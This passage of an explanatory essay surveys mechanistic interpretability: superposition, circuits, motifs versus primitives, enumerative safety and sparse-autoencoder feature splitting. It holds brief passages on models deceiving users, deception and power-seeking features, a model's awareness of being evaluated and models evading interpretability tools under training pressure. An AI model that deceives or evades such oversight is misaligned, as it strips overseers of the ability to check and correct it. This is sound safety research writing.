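# Does understanding a neural network require listing all its parts or finding its reusable primitives?

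## What do "parts" and "primitives" mean in a neural network?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that studies how a neural network computes its outputs. Researchers examine the numbers inside a trained network and try to work out what they represent and how the network uses them. They have to investigate this because engineers design the training procedure but do not decide what the network learns from it, as Barez, Wu and colleagues note in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field.

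Researchers disagree about what it takes to understand a neural network. Some want a catalogue of everything the network represents and computes. Others look for a short list of operations that the network reuses, hoping that these explain most of its behaviour. Few people hold strictly to either view, and the dispute is hard to follow without knowing what researchers count as a part and when they consider an operation to be repeated.

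### Layers, activations and the residual stream

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another through a series of steps called layers. The first list encodes the input, such as the pixels of a photograph. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored values called weights, adds up the products and passes on the results, which are called activations. Training sets the weights, while the activations change with the input. A neuron is one position in a layer's list, so its activation is a single number. In InceptionV1, an image classifier used in much of the early research, each neuron computes a weighted sum of the activations in the previous layer and outputs that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise.

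Language models such as ChatGPT and Claude have a different design, the transformer. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers, or vector, for each one. A layer does not replace this vector. It computes something from it and adds the result back in, so that after layer $\ell$, leaving out a rescaling step, the vector is

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

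where $h_0$ encodes the token itself and $\text{Attn}_k$ and $\text{MLP}_k$ are the outputs of the two halves of layer $k$. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own, but every layer reads from it and adds to it, and whatever a layer adds stays there until a later layer cancels it.

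The attention half of a layer consists of attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. One set of weights in a head determines which tokens it copies from, and a separate set determines what it copies. The other half, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on each token separately and contains the layer's neurons. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions (the numbers in its vector). Elhage and colleagues point out that halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by 100 to one, and everything they pass on has to fit into that one vector.

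### Features, superposition and circuits

Much of the field's vocabulary comes from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay by OpenAI researchers who had spent thousands of hours examining single neurons, mostly in InceptionV1. *Zoom In* claims that features are the fundamental units of neural networks and correspond to directions in activation space, that weights connect features into circuits, and that analogous features and circuits form in different models and on different tasks. It labels all three claims as speculative and compares them to Theodor Schwann's three 1839 claims about cells, two of which survive in modern biology and the third of which was badly wrong.

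A curve detector is the essay's simplest example of a feature. One early layer of InceptionV1 contains neurons that respond to curved edges with a radius of about 60 pixels, each neuron preferring a different orientation. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that these neurons detect curves. They generated images to activate a neuron as strongly as possible, and the images showed curves. When they rotated photographs that activated one detector, it stopped firing and the detector for the next orientation started. They also set the weights of a curve detector by hand, based on their account of how it works, and the result behaved much like the original. They conceded that they could not rule out some other, rare kind of image that also makes the neurons fire. This is a problem for anyone who wants a complete catalogue, because curve detectors are among the best-studied features in any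 network.

Other neurons, called polysemantic, have no single meaning. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The images that activate it most show whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets rather than a subtle trait they share. Polysemantic neurons make wiring hard to interpret because if two connected neurons have five meanings each, there are 25 possible connections between those meanings.

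This is why the essay defines features as directions rather than neurons. A direction is a weighted combination of neurons, say 0.8 of one and 0.6 of another, and the strength of the feature on a given input is the activation vector's projection onto that direction. A single neuron is a special case. Later papers tighten the definition in different ways. Barez and colleagues require that a feature both predict the presence of a concept and have a causal effect on the behaviour associated with it, and they allow shapes other than straight directions. Bereska and Gavves, in their review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), require that a feature not break down into simpler independent factors. They also report an exception to the rule that features are directions: some language models store the days of the week around a circle. The choice of definition matters for a catalogue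 because a list of indecomposable units, unlike a list of causally relevant ones, presupposes that decomposition stops somewhere.

InceptionV1 also shows how polysemantic neurons can arise. A neuron in one of its middle layers detects cars by responding to windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. The next layer has no neuron dedicated to cars. Instead, the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues named this superposition and interpreted it as a way to use fewer neurons. Later layers can still distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two seldom appear in the same picture.

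For example, suppose that a layer has two neurons and has to store three features, represented by three arrows of length one in a plane, 120 degrees apart. The layer stores a feature by adding its arrow to the activations, and a later layer retrieves it by projecting the activations onto the same arrow and setting negative results to zero. If only the first feature is present, the projections are 1, −½ and −½, which become 1, 0 and 0, so the features are recovered exactly. If the first two features are present together, the projections are ½, ½ and −1, and both features come back at half strength. This is a small case of a toy model that Bereska and Gavves describe, in which $\mathbf{h} = W\mathbf{x}$ compresses the features $\mathbf{x}$ and $\mathbf{x}' = \text{ReLU}(W^{T}\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b})$ recovers them. The tradeoff improves greatly with more dimensions, because a space of $n$ dimensions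 has at most $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $n$.

Counting a network's neurons therefore doesn't show how many features it has. It is uncertain how far superposition explains what happens inside language models. Barez and colleagues still class it as a hypothesis for these models, and they cite work in which polysemantic neurons arose even though the network had enough neurons for every feature to have its own.

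A circuit is a set of features together with the weights that connect them. Curve detectors are the standard example. Each one draws mainly on cruder curve detectors in an earlier layer. The weights linking it to the crude detector of the same orientation are laid out in the shape of a curve, and the weights from detectors of the opposite orientation are negative. Olah and colleagues valued circuits because claims about them can be shown to be false. Anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights. But a claim about a dozen features covers very little of the whole model. In language models, researchers often draw circuits with whole attention heads and MLPs as the nodes, so "part" can mean anything from a single direction to half a layer.

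### Motifs, primitives and universality

Some features and circuits repeat, so we might be able to understand a network without cataloguing every one of them. Papers tend to conflate three kinds of repetition: within one network, across tasks and across networks.

Within one network, the clearest example is the feature family. The curve detectors in a layer all detect the same shape at different angles, together covering the full circle, so one description plus an angle is enough to specify each of them. Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, an informal note on the field's long-term goals, calls such families one of the biggest hopes for understanding large models. He compares a network to a database, which can hold a vast number of entries and still be understandable because it is structured. He also points to neurons in language models that seem to respond to a particular token in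 a particular language, forming a family that varies by token and language instead of by angle.

A motif is more abstract because it is a repeated pattern of connections, and the features it connects may differ each time. The essay's best example is a circuit for dog heads in InceptionV1. Over three layers, the network keeps two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right, and each inhibits the other. Both then feed into neurons that respond to heads facing either way. Olah and colleagues call this "unioning over cases". It surprised them because the network could have used a much cruder method, such as detecting eyes, fur and snout in any arrangement. The same pattern would work for any object with several distinct views, and a researcher who has understood it once can recognise it elsewhere.

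The word "motif" came to neural networks from biology. Molecular biologists first used it for short patterns that recur in genetic sequences, and Shen-Orr, Milo and colleagues (2002), in *Network motifs in the transcriptional regulation network of Escherichia coli*, extended it to networks of genes that switch one another on and off. Milo, Shen-Orr and colleagues (2002), in *Network motifs*, defined a motif statistically, as a pattern of connections that occurs significantly more often in a real network than in randomised ones. They found such patterns in gene networks, the neurons of the worm *C. elegans*, food webs and the World Wide Web. Some researchers still count patterns in artificial networks in a similar way. *Identifying structural design principles shaping the computational abilities of recurrent neural networks* (2026) sorts every trio of units in small networks into one of 16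 wiring types and uses the counts, among other measures, to predict how well each network computes. The 2020 essay uses the term without this statistical test. Its motifs are patterns that experienced observers kept noticing, and it doesn't count how often they occur or estimate how often they would occur by chance.

Gene circuits also give a reason not to equate a wiring pattern with an operation. Payne and Wagner (2015), in *Function does not follow form in gene regulatory circuits*, simulated all 16,777,216 possible versions of a three-gene circuit in a simple model where each gene is either on or off. The circuits fell into 104 wiring patterns. Every pattern could perform at least 12 functions, depending on how each gene combined its incoming signals, and more than three quarters of the functions could arise from more than one pattern. The result depends partly on what counts as a function.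 *Form and function in gene regulatory networks* finds a clear link between wiring and behaviour when behaviour is described more abstractly, as the overall layout of a circuit's possible states. Still, a researcher who finds the same wiring twice in a neural network cannot assume, without looking at the exact weights, that it does the same thing both times.

A primitive is an operation that a model uses in many tasks, and it is identified by what it does, not by its location or wiring. In *AlgoTrace*, Lippl, McGee and colleagues (2025) define an "algorithmic primitive" as a minimal computational operation that they observe in a reasoning process. For example, a language model may retrieve the nearest neighbour when it plans a short route through a set of cities. To test whether a primitive is general, they extract a vector associated with it from the model's activations on one task, add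 that vector to the activations on another task, and check whether the same operation becomes more frequent there. The test does not consider whether the wiring recurs. Even if unioning over cases were a motif that occurred in a hundred places in InceptionV1, it would be a primitive only if someone showed that the occurrences perform one operation that different tasks use.

Universality means that the same features or circuits recur in separately trained networks. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in four image classifiers of different designs (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a residual network). They suspected that the pattern was general, though they called their evidence anecdotal and limited to a few low-level features. If universality held in its strongest form, they wrote, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" and look for its entries in every new model.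 If it mostly failed, researchers would have to study a handful of socially important models one at a time and hope that those models stopped changing every year. Reviewers now distinguish a strong version, in which different networks learn the same features and circuits, from a weak version, in which they learn similar solutions but may implement them differently. Bereska and Gavves judge the weak version better supported, as do Barez and colleagues.

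These kinds of repetition can easily occur separately. A network could use one operation in every task it performs, while a second network, trained from a different random start, solved the same tasks in another way. Two networks could also contain identical curve detectors and never use them for more than one purpose. Olah uses "motif" for patterns that repeat within a network and "universality" for patterns that repeat between networks. Bereska and Gavves define motifs as repeated patterns within a network that also emerge across models and tasks, which combines all three kinds in one term. On that definition, the discovery of curve detectors in a fourth image classifier looks like evidence for a small library of operations, even though it doesn't show how many operations any of the classifiers uses.

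### The enumeration view and the primitives view

The enumeration view holds that understanding a model, or vouching for its safety, requires a complete catalogue of its parts. Its appeal comes mostly from safety, because a partial catalogue leaves room for exceptions to any claim that a model will never do a certain thing. Olah suggests that a complete set of features might let researchers reason about all of a model's behaviour by enumerating over those features, though he calls the suggestion vague and highly speculative. Barez and colleagues describe a current programme with a similar aim, called "ambitious interpretability". Its proponents argue that only full understanding can rule out hidden failure modes, and they accept that today's tools fall far short of it. The main tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a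 few directions from a long learned list.

On the primitives view, a small library of recurring operations is enough to explain most of what a model does. Elhage and colleagues studied transformers with no MLPs and at most two layers, hoping to find simple algorithmic patterns that would carry over to larger models. They found induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. Lippl and colleagues make the stronger claim that the reasoning of language models can be understood as a walk through algorithmic primitives. Their evidence covers only four kinds of multi-step problem, such as route planning and competition mathematics, and they do not claim to have measured whether primitives explain most of what a model does.

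The two views differ in their unit of explanation, which may be a thing the network represents or an operation it performs, and in coverage, or how much of the network an explanation has to reach. These choices are independent, so either unit can go with any degree of coverage. Bereska and Gavves say that mechanistic interpretability aims to specify a network's computation completely, perhaps as explicitly as pseudocode. This aim takes operations as the unit and requires full coverage. Researchers studying Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, relied on one represented property and made no attempt at coverage. They found a single direction connected with the model's awareness that it was under evaluation, and suppressed it to see how the model would otherwise behave. Barez and colleagues cite this as useful work that leaves the underlying mechanism largely unexplained.

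Evidence about which unit to use therefore does not settle how much of the model an explanation covers, or vice versa. Proof that a model reuses an operation in fifty tasks would support using operations as the unit, but it would not show how much of the model's behaviour lies outside those tasks. A longer and cleaner list of features would improve coverage without showing that features are the right unit.

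Researchers also disagree about the order of work, and both camps can quote the 2020 essay. Olah and colleagues thought that studying motifs might matter more in the long run than studying individual circuits, but they expected it to go better once researchers had a solid base of well-understood circuits to generalise from. They did not say how large that base would have to be. If a few dozen circuits are enough, researchers can stop cataloguing early. If motifs become visible only after someone has undone superposition across a whole model, as Olah suspected of language models in 2023, researchers will have to do much of the work of a complete list before they can look for a small library of motifs.

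## Why would anyone want a complete list of a model's features?

Developers would like to promise that a model will never deliberately deceive its users. Testing can't support such a promise. If testers draw a million prompts at random from ordinary use and see no deception, they can be 95% confident that the model deceives on fewer than about three in a million prompts of that kind, but they learn nothing about other kinds. No one could test every prompt, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{470}$ different 100-token texts. Olah notes that machine learning normally deals with averages over a distribution of inputs, whereas a claim that a model will never lie is about its worst case, including on inputs unlike those in its training. He thinks the problem may be slightly easier because only "deliberate" failures matter, though he finds it very unclear how to define them.

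A complete list of features is supposed to get around this. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) made the case in a few pages near the end of *Toy Models of Superposition*, a paper mostly about very small artificial networks.

### From every input to every feature

There is no practical limit to the inputs a model might receive, but its weights are fixed once training ends. If features are the basic units of its computation, then whatever the model does on an untried input, it does with features it already has. Anyone with the whole list could check a safety claim against each feature instead of each input. Elhage and colleagues describe this as having a "universal quantifier", the logician's "for all", over the units of the network's computation. The claim that developers want to make is

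$$\forall x \in X:\ \text{the model does not deceive on input } x$$

and the claim that a complete list would let them check is

$$\forall f \in F:\ \text{feature } f \text{ takes no part in circuit } C$$

The set of inputs $X$ is far too large to search, but the list of features $F$ is finite. The paper also suggests that enumeration could help with "unknown unknowns", dangers that nobody thought to test for, because the list would in a sense cover everything the network does.

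The second claim doesn't imply the first, and the paper doesn't say it does. It calls enumeration a significant step towards showing that certain circuits don't exist, but someone would still have to show that the model cannot deceive without them. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), an early paper on applying that tool to language models, uses the name "enumerative safety" and makes the stronger claim that a complete list would provide a guarantee against behaviours such as deception, though it also calls this "an ambitious dream".

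Elhage and colleagues suggest using the list to support the claim that all the "deceptive behavior" features "do not participate in circuits X, Y and Z". It would be simpler to look for a deception feature and declare the model safe if there isn't one, but they reject this in a footnote because they expect any model that has to represent the world to represent bad behaviour as well. A model could hardly summarise a novel about a con artist, or flag a fraudulent email, without some representation of deceit.

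Later work supports the footnote. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) reports features for deception, power seeking and sycophancy in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and they influence the model's output in ways that fit their labels. The paper cautions that the mere existence of these features shouldn't change anyone's view of how dangerous models are, and that a satisfactory analysis would probably require understanding the circuits they belong to. The list would therefore have to record not only each feature's name but also which parts of the network read the feature and what they do with it. It would also have to be complete. If a model has forty features connected with deceit and researchers have found thirty-nine, the missing one may feed circuit X.

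CeSIA's *Critiques of Interpretability*, a page from an AI safety textbook, objects that risk often comes more from high-level behaviours than from individual features. That is a good argument against searching for dangerous features one by one. It is weaker against the claim in the footnote, which is about circuits. But someone still has to work out which circuits would amount to dangerous behaviour, and the 2022 paper gives no method for that.

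### What it means to solve superposition

In a layer with no superposition, where every feature has its own neuron, a list of the neurons is a list of the features. Superposition breaks this correspondence, but anyone who knows the feature directions can restore it. In the earlier example, a layer with two neurons stores three features as arrows 120 degrees apart. If the layer's activations match the first arrow exactly, the first feature alone, at strength 1, could have produced them. But the three arrows add up to zero, so raising all three strengths equally doesn't change the activations, and strengths of 2, 1 and 1 would produce them too. Methods from compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics, handle this ambiguity by choosing the combination with the fewest active features. When few features are active at once, this is the right combination with high probability.

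The result is a longer vector with one entry per feature, like the activations of a larger network without superposition. Elhage and colleagues call this "unfolding" the activations. They treat listing features and unfolding as the same problem, because a list of features makes unfolding possible and an unfolded network makes the features easy to list. They call any method that allows enumeration a "solution to superposition", whether it prevents superposition or decodes it afterwards.

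Compressed sensing also gives a rough idea of how long the list could be. In standard settings, recovering a vector with $k$ active entries out of $n$ requires at least on the order of $k\log(n/k)$ dimensions. If each feature is active one time in a thousand, then $k = n/1000$, and a layer can hold at most about 145 features per dimension, up to an unspecified constant factor. For 10,000 dimensions, that limit is over a million features, and it would be higher if features were rarer. Elhage and colleagues caution that the connection between these theorems and their networks is not entirely straightforward.

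*Toy Models of Superposition* argues that much other interpretability work, including the study of circuits, also depends on solving superposition. Even simple checks can go wrong under superposition, because unrelated features can point partly in the same direction. For example, an auditor might wrongly flag an input as manipulative because its activations point in nearly the same direction as those from known manipulative examples.

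One of the paper's three routes to a solution is to train models without superposition. In the toy networks, this only takes an added penalty on the activations, $\lambda\lVert h\rVert_1$, though it makes the networks perform somewhat worse. A language model's performance would probably drop much more, because so many of its features are rare. The paper's example is that language models have learned about several of its authors, whose names presumably come up less than once in a million tokens. Without superposition, a model would need extra neurons to represent such people or would have to leave them out. However, the real constraint on a model is how much arithmetic it does, and the number of neurons matters only because more neurons usually mean more arithmetic. Mixture-of-experts models weaken that link by dividing their neurons into blocks and running only a few blocks on each input.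 Elhage and colleagues expected such models to have less superposition, and saw this as a reason to think that competitive models with none might be possible.

Another route is to take an ordinary model and look for the feature directions after training. Suppose that $H$ is a matrix of a layer's activations, with one row per input. The task is to find

$$H \approx AB$$

where each row of $B$ is a feature direction and $A$, which is mostly zeros, gives the strength of each feature on each input. This doesn't harm the model, but no one knows in advance how many rows $B$ should have. It is also a huge computation. For a large language model, $H$ would have something like millions of columns and billions of rows, and the paper guesses that the factorisation might need to be a thousand or more times larger. Sparse autoencoders are the main attempt at this route, and so far their lists have been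 incomplete.

The third option combines the other two by training a model with less superposition and then decoding what is left. A small reduction should barely affect performance, because training settles at a level of superposition where slight changes make little difference. Elhage and colleagues thought all three options were feasible if the model didn't need to be competitive, but very difficult for modern language models.

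Elhage and colleagues also considered the more modest goal of identifying features on a narrow range of inputs, such as medical text. In their toy networks, features that tend to occur together often end up at right angles to one another, so within that range a researcher might be able to read them off as if there were no superposition. But they doubted that such local accounts could support safety claims, which have to hold for everything the model was trained on and for inputs outside it. Like testing, a local account leaves the model's behavior on other inputs unknown.

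### Making the list readable

Eight months later, in *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah kept the complete list as a "north star" but asked how anyone could understand a list that long. He argued that the space of possible activations is far too large to explore, because its volume grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so researchers break it into features that they can think about separately. If there are too many features, researchers will have to take a similar step again and find how the features are organised.

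Feature families are the simplest case. Olah also hoped that a network's wiring might sort its features. When an image classifier is built with separate branches, related neurons gather in the same branch during training, a little like regions in a brain. A small experiment suggested that the weights of networks without branches have a similar organisation. If features connect more strongly to related features than to unrelated ones, researchers could use those connections to map them. This evidence comes from vision models, and the sorting into branches breaks down in their later layers, probably because of superposition. Overlapping unrelated features causes the least interference, but it would make the connections a poor guide to which features are related. Olah therefore still treats superposition as the first problem to solve.

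His comparison with a database suggests how a complete list could be useful even if no one reads it. People who use a large database learn how it is organised and then run queries over every row. Descriptions of feature families are less useful for guaranteeing that a model is safe, because they cover typical members and a safety claim depends on the exceptions. A query can find an exception only if someone has recorded the property that makes it exceptional.

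The other way to deal with a very long list is to have AI systems read it. Olah thought this might be necessary but hoped to avoid it. He compared it to the computer proof of the four colour theorem, which no human can follow. His more practical worry was that people who use one AI system to audit another need a reason to trust the auditor. He suspected that many ways of providing that reason would make interpretability fail in the same situations as other safety methods.

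### Is everything in a network a feature?

The enumeration argument depends on several assumptions about how networks represent things. According to the weak linear representation hypothesis, which now has plenty of evidence, networks represent many properties as directions. According to the strong version, everything a network represents is a direction. A readable catalogue also requires each direction to have a single meaning that people can understand on its own. Critics call the strong version plus this requirement the strong feature hypothesis. They admit that few researchers may believe it in full, but argue that the plan to list all the features and check each one depends on it.

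A neural network could have internal variables that are hard to label, like the loop counter in a computer program. If a program uses a counter to repeat a step ten times, it can't work without the counter, but the counter doesn't correspond to anything in its input or output. Researchers usually label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly, and for a counter those texts might have nothing obvious in common. This is a problem with the labelling method more than with the idea of a list. Researchers could write a sensible entry for the counter if they described each feature by what reads it and what it changes, as the claim about circuits X, Y and Z requires anyway. But then they couldn't approve features one at a time, because no entry makes sense without the others.

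A longer list may also explain less. In Jorge Luis Borges's short story "Funes the Memorious", a man with a perfect memory gives every number its own name, such as "the Whale", and cannot see that this is the opposite of a number system. Similarly, a network might represent coloured shapes using 100 directions for colours and another 100 for shapes. A list of 200 features would describe it well, but a tool with room for more might learn a separate entry for each combination, giving 10,000 entries that hide the fact that colour and shape vary independently. At the extreme, a tool could learn one entry per training example and reproduce the activations perfectly without explaining anything. Olah's interest in feature families is partly a response to this problem, but he expects to find the structure after compiling the features, which won't work if compiling them destroys it.

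The most damaging objection is that a system can have knowledge it doesn't represent anywhere, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett called tacit representation. A chess player may picture the board, but if using that picture required consulting an inner rule, and using that rule required consulting another, the player would never finish. At some point the player must simply be built or trained to do the right thing. AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, can choose a move by searching through many positions, and the reason for the choice may not be written down in any single place. Bacteria act much as if they were trying to maximise their number of descendants, but they don't represent that goal. If a model could deceive people in a similarly tacit way, it might do so even if all its deception features stayed out of circuits X, Y and Z.

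These examples show that tacit deception is possible, but not that language models are likely to engage in it. AlphaZero's search is ordinary code that runs alongside its neural network, and most language models have nothing comparable. Sustained deception also seems to require keeping track of what the other person believes, and a model might well represent that explicitly. Defenders of enumeration can add that a neural network's tacit knowledge is in its weights, so a catalogue of every circuit would include it. But an auditor would have to recognise deception from the circuits alone, with no deception feature to start from. A million features form about half a trillion pairs, and circuits can involve more than two features.

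Researchers still have reason to look for features. They can show that a model has a worrying mechanism by finding one example and testing it, which requires only the weak hypothesis. Ruling out such a mechanism requires the strong hypothesis, a finished list and a correct account of every entry. Much of the success of feature-finding so far has been in showing that mechanisms are present, but the argument for a complete list depends on being able to rule them out.

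*Against blanket arguments against interpretability* defends interpretability without requiring a complete list of features, arguing that understanding AI systems down to the neuron is neither likely nor desirable. The defence relies on the possibility that networks, like physical materials, have levels that people can study separately. An engineer can work out whether a bridge is stable without tracking its crystal structure, because the small-scale details affect the large scale only through a few well-understood quantities such as strain and heat. Similarly, if only a handful of high-level behaviours, such as deception, are active as a model produces each token, an auditor could check those and ignore most of the lower-level detail. The essay calls this a "plausible myth" and gives none of its scenarios a probability above 50%. Any guarantee based on this approach would depend on showing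 that the levels are separable, which the essay acknowledges may be hard to prove.

### Who argues for complete understanding now?

In their survey, Barez and colleagues recommend ambitious interpretability to anyone whose main goal is to guarantee the absence of harmful behaviour in the long term, but note that its results still come mainly from small, controlled settings. They also report the view that waiting for full understanding before deploying a model could be impractical or even counterproductive, since partial understanding and good behavioural safeguards may be enough for most uses. The main alternative, pragmatic interpretability, aims for progress on specific safety tasks without a full explanation. In their proposal for a *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno designed the programme around the debate between the two approaches.

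In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao (2025), an OpenAI researcher writing in a personal capacity, gives two reasons for wanting to understand networks fully. First, we often can't tell from behaviour alone what is going on, for instance whether a model is scheming. He compares behavioural experiments to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which can leave a programmer with wrong assumptions that a debugger would expose at once. Second, future systems will probably look very different from current ones, and people who know why a safety method works have a better chance of knowing when it will stop working.

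Gao has no rigorous definition of full understanding, so he proposes measuring progress with increasingly strict tests. One test replaces a feature's activations with values predicted from its written explanation, and another intervenes on the parts of a network that an explanation treats as irrelevant. Both check whether the model still performs as well. He says every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests of this kind, which he takes to mean that the field has plenty of room to improve.

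Gao's evidence that it is improving comes from circuits. In 2022, researchers explained how a small language model identifies which of two people in a sentence is receiving something. Their circuit left out the MLPs and still had more than 1,500 channels, spread over more than two dozen attention heads with 64 each. Gao and his colleagues can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. He acknowledges that the comparison is not quite fair, because his team trained new models to have simple circuits, whereas the earlier team studied an existing model. Neurons picked at random from the new models are also much harder to interpret than those in the chosen circuits. His next target is a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018. He expects that studying small models this closely might reveal recurring motifs,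 which would make larger models easier to understand. The 2020 circuits essay proposed working in the same order.

A commenter on Gao's essay replied that full human understanding is unattainable because reality is very detailed, AI systems take on much of that detail, and no one can hold it all in their head. Asking only for correct answers to specific questions doesn't help, because a perfectly reliable answer requires an argument that nothing elsewhere in the model would overturn it. Another commenter defended the ambitious approach, arguing that developers who use an interpretability tool to steer training create pressure for models to develop in ways the tool can't detect. A deeper understanding might hold up better under that pressure and would help developers fix problems at their source.

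It is also hard to know when an explanation is finished. Barez and colleagues describe a series of studies of small networks that had learned the operations of mathematical groups. One team explained the algorithm, a second argued that this explanation was incomplete and offered another, and a third showed that both were incomplete and proposed a broader one that covered both. If this can happen with a small network doing one well-defined mathematical task, a claim to have listed everything in a language model would need very strong support.

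The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, has tested how far full understanding of a network can currently go. ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny models released in January 2026, includes networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. The simplest of these handles sequences of two numbers and has ten parameters. ARC's researchers divided its possible inputs into regions and worked out what the network computes in each. They predicted an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate.

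The researchers count this as full understanding by a standard called surprise accounting. It adds up, in bits, how many facts about the weights they had to check and how surprising the network's accuracy remains after the explanation. The total should be no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting the network. Here it was about 40 bits, which they think plausibly meets the standard. This limit keeps a long list of facts from counting as an explanation. They could in principle explain a deeper network the same way, region by region, but the number of regions grows exponentially with depth, and the explanation would soon contain more information than the weights.

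The largest model that ARC more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. The next one that its researchers studied closely has 432, handles sequences of ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. They found some of its features. One neuron tracks roughly the largest number so far, excluding the most recent, and others compute the largest number with a particular position left out. Using this idea, they built a network by hand that is 99% accurate. But their account covers only five of the trained network's 16 neurons, most of the other eleven have denser connections, and the small errors in their approximations add up. They still can't explain why the trained network works as well as it does, or predict its accuracy as efficiently as they could measure it by running the network on random inputs.

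ARC responds to this difficulty by dropping the requirement that people understand the explanation. It wants algorithms that find explanations automatically and use them to predict how a model will behave, including on inputs unlike its training data. It calls this approach "ambitious" and "mechanistic" but perhaps not "interpretability". In the 2026 essay *Returning to ARC*, the organisation's executive director says the plan rests on two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which the director considers very likely. The second is that explaining what a network does is not much harder than training it, which the director gives less than even odds. The director estimates that ARC has about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete, and considers ambitious mechanistic interpretability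 a similar bet that is significantly less likely to succeed.

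## Why do features keep splitting as the list gets longer?

Researchers have to choose the length of a sparse autoencoder's list before they train it. When they make the list longer, some of its latents (the entries) split into several narrower ones, which they call feature splitting. If a model has a fixed set of features, the length shouldn't matter much once the list has room for them all. Splitting therefore raises the question of whether a longer list is closer to the model's real features or just divides the same activations more finely.

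### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers first collect activation vectors from one place in a language model, such as the residual stream after a particular layer, while the model processes a large amount of text. The encoder, which is the first half of the autoencoder, turns each vector $\mathbf{x}$ into a longer vector $\mathbf{f}$ with one number per latent:

$$\mathbf{f} = \text{ReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}\right)$$

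ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, so each latent is either off or active with some positive strength. Each latent also has a direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ of length one. The decoder multiplies the directions by the strengths and adds up the results to get an approximation of the original vector:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Training adjusts the weights, the offsets $\mathbf{b}$ and the directions to reduce a loss with two terms:

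$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the strengths, which pushes the autoencoder to reconstruct each vector from only a few latents. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction. The directions have a fixed length because the autoencoder could otherwise lower the penalty by making them longer and the strengths smaller. Some newer designs, called TopK, drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ strongest latents for each vector.

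Nothing in the loss refers to meaning. People, or other language models, label the latents afterwards.

In *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), Anthropic researchers tried this on a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, about the simplest language model that nobody could yet explain. They had also tried to train models with no superposition, but gave up because the neurons still had several meanings. They use a small example to show why a neuron with several meanings can lower a model's loss. Suppose four equally common features never occur together, and each calls for a different next token. If a model has a single on-off neuron and uses it for one feature, its average loss is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If the neuron fires for two of the features, the loss falls to $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$.

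*Towards Monosemanticity* decomposed an ordinary model after training, with 8 billion activation vectors and dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 latents. It used sparse autoencoders rather than more powerful methods partly because those methods might recover features that the model itself cannot read. The following year, Templeton and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, with a dictionary of 34 million latents. Larger dictionaries had latents for individual chemical elements that smaller ones lacked, and whether a concept had a latent depended largely on how often it occurred in the data.

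### How one latent becomes three

The standard example of splitting involves base64, a way of writing data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. Bricken and colleagues found one base64 latent in their dictionary of 512 latents, and it was active throughout such strings. Their dictionary of 4,096 had three, which together covered about the same text, and their dictionary of 16,384 had many more.

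One of the three latents preferred letters and another preferred digits. These two predicted mostly the same next tokens, except that the digit latent made further digits much less likely. This makes sense because the tokeniser would have merged neighbouring digits into one token, so a digit token is usually followed by something else. The third latent seemed to follow no rule until the researchers noticed that it responded strongly to a token that decodes to six spaces. It was active on base64 strings that encode readable text. No one had thought to look for this distinction, and it suggests that at least some splits reflect real differences in what the model computes.

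The researchers conjectured that an autoencoder with unlimited room would return an idealised set of "true features". Many of these would be closely related and have similar directions, and a smaller dictionary would merge them into broader latents. If so, splitting would support the enumeration view, because a short list would be a summary of the full one and not knowing the correct length wouldn't matter much. But the researchers also saw latents sometimes merge as well as split when the dictionary grew, which fits the conjecture less neatly because the broad and narrow latents didn't form a simple tree.

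### Why training favours combinations

An unlimited dictionary might not return true features, because the loss can be lower when latents stand for combinations of features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a small version of the coloured-shapes example. A network represents three colours and three shapes, each with its own direction, and every input has one colour and one shape. A dictionary of six latents can describe every input with two active latents, such as "blue" and "square". A dictionary of nine can have one latent for each combination, so only one is active at a time.

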